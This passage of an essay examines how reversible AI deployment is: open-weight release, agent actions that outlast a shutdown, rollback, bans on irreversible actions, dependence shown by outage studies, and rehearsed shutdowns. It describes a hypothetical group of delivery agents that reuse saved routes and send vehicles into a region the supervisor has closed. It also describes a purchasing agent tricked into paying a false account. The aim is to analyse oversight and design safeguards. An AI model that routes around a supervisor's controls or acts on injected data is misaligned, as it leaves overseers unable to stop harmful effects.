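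These controls would do much less to prevent harms that need little computing. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year or less. Controlling hardware could therefore delay mass use of a dangerous model, but it would probably not stop a few skilled criminals.

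### The case for releasing weights

People who favour open release have answers to much of this. AI Frontiers accepts that open models "may be impossible to withdraw from circulation" if people discover their dangerous abilities only after release, but still argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default.

#### Whether one more open model adds much risk

In terms of option value, a closed model is not equivalent to an open model of the same ability, because the closed model's developer can still withdraw it. The existence of similar closed models is therefore weaker support for the argument that a new open model does little harm if people can already get something similar. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.

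When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with a higher overall score, had been available for download for four weeks. Nobody could withdraw that level of general ability any longer, so Amazon gave up little by publishing. This argument is strong only when a comparable open model already exists. Moonshot could not have made it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because no earlier open-weight model had scored as high.

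This argument is also weak when no equivalent model exists yet. A developer might reason that someone else will publish a similar model in a few months anyway. If several developers reason like this, each may publish because it expects the others to, and similar models will arrive earlier than they otherwise would have. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add overall.

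#### Research, competition and local control

Open weights clearly benefit research. Independent researchers used DeepSeek's R1 to study the safety of a model close to the frontier, and AISI says that some of its safety work requires access to weights. Such research complicates the option value argument, because its findings may improve decisions about later models, even though they come too late to inform the release of the model studied. Developers could get part of this benefit by giving vetted auditors full access to unreleased weights. AISI considers such access one of the two most important safety measures for open-weight models.

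Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of what people can do with models they own. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. East African farmers diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to want open models, but a cassava model does not need frontier weights, so they have little bearing on whether a developer should publish its most powerful model.

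AI Frontiers argues that the best models should be open because otherwise workers, small firms and public agencies will have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies, an outcome it calls "digital feudalism". In the invented example without a rival, open release becomes the better choice if the value of a benign open model rises from 10 units to more than about 12.4. Open models lag by only three months, so relying on slightly older ones seems to sacrifice little. But the lag is short because some developers publish models close to the frontier, and it might grow if they all stopped.

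The same essay argues that governments should restrict open models only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. This conflicts directly with the 1974 argument, which applies before such evidence exists. By the time a government is confident that a model is dangerous, it may have no way to act on the individual copies.

AI Frontiers argues more convincingly that safety depends on more than the developer. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders. In the original example, open release would be the better choice if such defences cut the harm from an open harmful model from 50 units to less than 28, while the loss under a successful withdrawal stayed at 10. These defences also work against every model, including those a government could never withdraw. Nobody knows how close today's defences come to achieving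 that reduction, and the answer probably varies between kinds of harm.

#### Protection from withdrawal

Some users benefit because an open model cannot be withdrawn. AISI says one advantage of open weights is that they provide a dependable base which providers "can't change or deprecate". Customers who lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks might value that reliability.

This is consistent with the option value argument. An option is valuable to whoever holds it, and the power to withdraw a model usually belongs to a company or a government, whose interests may differ from the users'. In the original example, suppose the developer or an official might permanently withdraw the model even though it is benign, losing all 8 units of its value. Open release becomes the better choice when the chance of this exceeds about 31%. A user who expects arbitrary shutdowns can therefore reasonably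 prefer open weights, even while thinking that a harmful model should be easy to stop.

A company could get this protection without the newest model's weights by using the latest hosted model and keeping a slightly older open-weight model ready on its own machines. This would also make the newest model less disruptive to withdraw, as an older hosted fallback would, so open weights could make closed models more reversible. It would work only if the older model was safe enough for anyone to keep permanently.

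## Effects that outlast a shutdown, and dependence that prevents one

Suppose a developer keeps every copy of a model on servers it controls and can switch the model off within an hour. Nobody has stolen the weights, and no rival has a similar model. Even then, the model's past work may go on doing harm after a shutdown, or people may rely on the model so heavily that nobody is willing to shut it down.

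### What a model leaves behind

A model that only answers questions, like the one that drafted the hospital's letters, affects the world through the people who act on its answers. An agent, a model that can act through other software, can also affect the world directly. It can pay a supplier, send a customer list to the wrong address or break into a computer, and shutting it down doesn't undo any of these actions.

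Software is a special case because a program written by a model doesn't need the model to run. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, measured this in cryptocurrency trading. The Ethereum blockchain is a public ledger that records when traders release a new trading program and what the program then does. Wu compared the ledger with a registry of AI outages. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its normal level. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual.

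The evidence is indirect because the ledger doesn't show who uses which AI service. But releases of programs unrelated to trading didn't fall, so a general slowdown on the blockchain is an unlikely explanation. If a model had put the same security flaw into thousands of programs, a shutdown would stop it from writing more flawed programs, but the existing ones would keep running until somebody found and repaired them.

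### Restoring, compensating and undoing

To engineers, a rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on agents that keep information between tasks and found that researchers use the word for three different operations. Suppose someone has tricked a purchasing agent into saving a false bank account number for a supplier, and the agent has begun to pay the supplier's invoices.

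| Operation | What it does | In the example | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-state rollback | Returns the agent's stored information to an earlier version | Restore the correct account number | The false number survives in summaries or in other agents' memories |
| Workflow rollback | Offsets the completed steps of a half-finished task | Cancel the open orders and release the budget | Some steps have no matching step that cancels them |
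| External-effect rollback | Reverses something that has already happened outside the system | Recover the money | The thief has withdrawn it |

Restoring the agent's memory is the easiest kind of reversal, because everything happens inside a system the operator controls. Workflow rollback comes from database engineering, where programmers pair each step with another that offsets it, such as a refund for a charge. Reversing an outside effect usually requires other people's cooperation, and sometimes it is impossible, as when people have already read a leaked medical record.

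Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, only 27 offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include all three operations, so the number that could reverse an outside effect is almost certainly smaller. None of the works reported how often a recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it took. The survey isn't complete, but the imbalance remained after Ding and colleagues ran fifteen extra rounds of searches on topics such as rollback and deletion. Companies may have built recovery tools that they haven't described in research papers.

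An agent's operator can find the affected payments only if the agent recorded which stored information it relied on for each one. Standard tests for agents check whether an agent completed its task correctly, not whether it kept this record.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also do damage, because the agent may repeat a request in slightly different words. A bank, for example, would treat a reworded payment request as a new instruction and pay twice. The agent may also reuse a permission it had already used up. To prevent this, the system has to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and give the restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it send the request again.

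### When only prevention works

If nobody can reverse an action's effect, it may be necessary to make the action impossible. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their own views.

In their model, a firm can limit the harm its agents do in three ways. It can review actions and block the bad ones, make actions easier to reverse, or prevent some actions altogether, for example by never giving the agent permission to make outside transfers. The firm also sets a limit on its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Without prevention, that average loss has a minimum:

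average loss in the worst 1% of sessions ≥ θ × min(1, p / 0.01)

Here θ is the smallest loss that an irreversible event can cause, and p is the probability of such an event in a session, under the worst conditions the firm considers. With θ at $50,000 and p at about 0.59%, the minimum is roughly $29,700. In a simulation, where many losses are much larger than θ, the figure is about $148,000. The firm's limit is $2,500, so no amount of review or reversibility is enough to meet it.

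The proof assumes that review and reversibility have no effect on the irreversible events, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review can block such an event with probability q, the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1 − q, and review can partly replace prevention. For the simulated figure, review would have to block at least 98% of the irreversible events. In another of their simulations, review can't examine every harmful action, and it blocks 90% of those it does examine.

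Nagaraj and Lee warn against reading these illustrative numbers as claims about any real system. For a real system, it is more useful to ask whether anything can intervene between the agent's decision and its effect. For instance, a bank can hold a transfer, but a message to a journalist arrives at once.

In the worked example, a unit of prevention also costs four times as much as a unit of review, but the cheapest plan that meets the firm's limits makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible.

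### When an old restriction stops working

A supervisor's controls can become useless without anyone switching them off. Han and Boyle illustrate this with a group of AI agents that runs a delivery service. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so if a region floods, a supervisor can close it by withholding its routes while deliveries continue elsewhere.

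The agents then get better at their jobs as checkers save verified routes for reuse and repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its permissions. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker uses a repaired link to send a dispatcher an old route, and vehicles enter the closed region. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but the dispatchers no longer need them. This resembles StocaMine, where the right to remove the waste remained after the ability to do so was gone.

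The remedy is to add a new control before the old one fails. For example, a dispatch gate could block any vehicle that lacks a current authorisation for its destination. The checkers could keep their old routes, because a route alone would no longer be enough to send out a vehicle. Han and Boyle call this a control handoff. The supervisor tests the new control, carries over any restriction already in force, and only then retires the old control.

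#### The revocability frontier

Han and Boyle use the term "revocability frontier" for the lowest risk that a supervisor can achieve at each level of useful service. One way to write it is:

R(s) = the smallest Risk(J) among authorised interventions J with Service(J) ≥ s

Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens after intervention J, allowing for how the agents might adapt. In the example, the prohibited effect is a vehicle entering a closed region. Service(J) is the amount of useful work that continues, which in the example is deliveries to other regions. Han and Boyle's test of reversibility, which limits risk to ε and requires at least u of service, then becomes R(u) ≤ ε. The frontier depends on what the agents have learned, so it moves over time.

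Some invented numbers show how it moves. Let ε be 2% and u be 80% of normal deliveries to other regions.

| Intervention | Risk at first | Risk after the agents learn | Other deliveries that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 1% | 60% | 95% |
| Close the dispatch gate | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Withholding routes is acceptable at first. After the agents learn, R(80%) is 60% if the supervisor has only the old control and 1% if it also has a gate. Without a gate, the supervisor can still stop the vehicles, but only by shutting down the whole service.

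Ordinary monitoring wouldn't reveal whether there is a gate, because speed and rule-following look the same either way. Somebody has to order a region closed to find out whether the order works. Even if a gate works, the supervisor may be unable to prove it, for example if the records omit that one agent has passed its authority to another.

Han and Boyle propose research but report no experiments. They suggest copying a group of agents, letting each copy store and delegate different things, and then giving every copy the same order to stop something. They accept that the study might find a gate requiring few resources to be enough. But their own example suggests a difficulty, because a designer has to know where to put the gate before the agents find a way around the old control, and further learning may open a path around the gate too.

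### How much people depend on AI

People and organisations also adapt to a model, which raises D, the loss caused by withdrawing it. They may lose skills, rebuild their work around the model or become attached to it. A company that has contracted to provide a service built on one model may also owe its customers compensation when the model is withdrawn, even if its staff could manage without it.

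#### Skills and habits

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Those people then did worse and gave up more readily than people who had worked alone throughout. The experiment shows how quickly help can affect unaided work, but not that people lose skills they already had. The people who worked alone had also practised more by the end.

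Using AI at work does not always create dependence. Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace even when it was down, apparently because they had learned from it.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and underestimated how long work would take. Some disliked asking other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. All ten said that using the models had held back their skills, and a junior developer admitted being unable to catch a bug.

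The participants also found that they understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and a couple found people more helpful than the models. The study is small, and it may understate dependence because participants chose to take part. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

Attachment is harder to measure. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper about Reddit discussions of the December 2024 ChatGPT outage, finds that emotional attachment and practical reliance overlap. People who post about an outage are probably more attached than most users, but a small group can still affect a developer's decision, as the GPT-4o protesters did.

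#### What happens during an outage

Outages give better evidence of what people do without AI, because nobody volunteers for them. The effects that researchers have measured vary a great deal:

| What people lost | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI services for eight hours, among cryptocurrency traders | Accounts releasing new trading programs fell by a third that day |
| ChatGPT, among small investors in shares | Trading volume was 5.6% lower |
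| ChatGPT in Italy, among software developers | No significant overall change in the amount or quality of work |

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, compares five-minute intervals during ChatGPT outages with intervals outside them. Small investors clearly use ChatGPT, but nearly all of their trading continued during the outages.

In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after an order from the data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied what Italian developers did on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, they found that less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so this is good evidence that people can give up a new tool, but weak evidence about whether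 they can give up one they have used for years.

Short outages can also be a poor guide to longer ones, because people wait for them to end. The cryptocurrency traders released fewer programs for a few days and then caught up, and one of the diarists planned to start on postponed tasks as soon as the study ended. During a withdrawal of several months, people couldn't postpone everything, but they would have more time to learn other ways of working.

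### Losing one model and losing all of them

Much of this matters less if users can switch to another model. One of the diarists preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok, a rival chatbot, rather than ask a colleague. During an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa's computing department suggested alternative tools for critical tasks and said it had seen no direct effect on campus users.

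But switching takes time. Wu found that while OpenAI's services were down, cryptocurrency traders released new programs at 68% of the normal rate. Other AI services were often available during these outages, so either many traders didn't switch or the substitutes didn't serve them as well. A company whose software calls a model automatically may need even longer because it has to test the replacement.

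When an AI service goes down, its users sometimes have few alternatives. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that all three services going down together is unusual. Users in the United States filed over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone (Tiwari, *Global AI Blackout*, 2026). *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, reported a failure at its Memphis computing centre, which also affected other companies using the centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

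Disruptions also seem to have become more frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that collects users' complaints about online services. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's usual level. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. However, complaints don't directly measure downtime. Ookla also used the median for the whole period as the usual level, so a service that gained many users would have more such days towards the end even if it were just as reliable.

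Easy switching therefore keeps D low when a developer withdraws one model, but not when every model must be withdrawn. It may even make losing them all more disruptive, because people who always switch to another model never practise working without one. A government might want to stop every model if researchers found a dangerous flaw common to all of them, or if an attack had compromised data centres that several developers use.

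### Leaks from a repository

Radioactive material can also leave a repository. After the containers fail, groundwater can carry it away, but usually slowly and along paths that geologists have studied, which gives officials time to monitor the water and warn the people who drink it. Water can still take an unexpected path. At Asse II, BGE took about two years to find the main stream of brine again after it shifted.

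AI has no comparable delay. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that companies can build AI improvements into their work almost at once, at little cost. A faulty model could therefore affect thousands of organisations in a day, through payments, messages and code that no single authority can track.

Some effects of an AI system would be easier to correct than a leak from a waste repository. A software company can replace a faulty program on millions of computers with one update, while cleaning an aquifer takes years. Disclosed secrets, stolen money and injuries are harder to correct than faulty software.

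Dependence has almost no counterpart in waste disposal. A town may want the jobs that a repository brings, but nobody needs a particular package of waste to stay underground the way a clinic might need a model to keep running.

### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Limits on irreversible actions

Shu and Wei propose that no AI system should have the authority to carry out a decision that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure. Part of their argument is about numbers. If each action has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one loss in N actions is:

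1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, an agent that takes a million actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A developer could test the agent thousands of times and never see it happen.

Shu and Wei add that AI systems should not directly control critical resources, such as weapons or large computing clusters, or expand their own powers without outside approval. They offer a proof that people stay in control under these limits, but it adds little because the limits already rule out the powers AI systems would need to take over. Their explanation of why such limits erode is more useful. Human review takes time and money, so competing firms have a reason to cut it back. Review can also continue as a formality after reviewers have stopped examining what they approve.

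For some actions, a delay may be less disruptive than a ban. If a bank holds an agent's large payments for a day, a reviewer has a chance to stop a bad one, and Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review can't reach the irreversible event no longer holds. Every legitimate payment held this way also arrives a day late. Neither a ban nor a delay helps with advice, because the person who follows it takes the irreversible step.

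#### Working substitutes

The right substitute depends on what might become unavailable. If a developer withdraws a single model, another model is enough, provided the customer has already tested it on the same work. The customer should also find out where the substitute runs, since two models in one data centre can fail together.

Using several models also reduces the damage from a fault in one of them. Nagaraj and Lee simulate how much money a firm would need to set aside per agent to cover bad losses. The firm would need $2,245 for a single agent, but only $153 per agent for a group of 256 that fail independently, because they rarely fail at the same time. If all 256 are built on the same model, it would need $782 per agent.

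Only simpler software or trained people can replace all the models at once. This is more expensive, because staff have to keep doing some of the work by hand to stay in practice, and they will usually do it more slowly. An organisation could limit the cost by keeping this backup only for the few tasks that can't wait. A health service would need people who can run emergency triage without AI, but it could leave letters for a week.

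#### Rehearsed shutdowns

A planned substitute for a model may fail when people first try to use it. To find out, an organisation can rehearse a shutdown by switching the model off for a fixed time and recording which work stops, which gets worse and what people use instead. It would need to rehearse losing one model and losing all of them separately, because staff who pass the first test by opening another chatbot could still fail the second. For a group of agents, the supervisor would also order one activity to stop and check that it stays stopped while the agents try to repair it.

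The four-day diary study by Oh and colleagues comes close to a shutdown rehearsal for individuals, and it found problems the participants hadn't expected. Unplanned outages can provide some of the same information with less effort. Wu's registry lists 709 disruptions lasting between an hour and a day at 17 AI developers from January 2025 to October 2026. An organisation could note what failed each time, though it would learn little about a shutdown lasting weeks.

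Studies that Wu cites found that AI assistants helped software developers complete about a quarter more tasks. If developers returned to their old pace without the assistant, each day of rehearsal would reduce that day's output by about a fifth. Four such days in a working year of 230 would reduce annual output by roughly 0.35%. The loss would be greater for developers who had lost skills or had never learned to work unaided.

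Rehearsing a shutdown can do harm in essential services. A hospital could start with one ward, bring in extra staff, and keep the model ready in case a patient was at risk. It would have to repeat the rehearsal whenever the model took over a new task, because the earlier one would not have covered that task.
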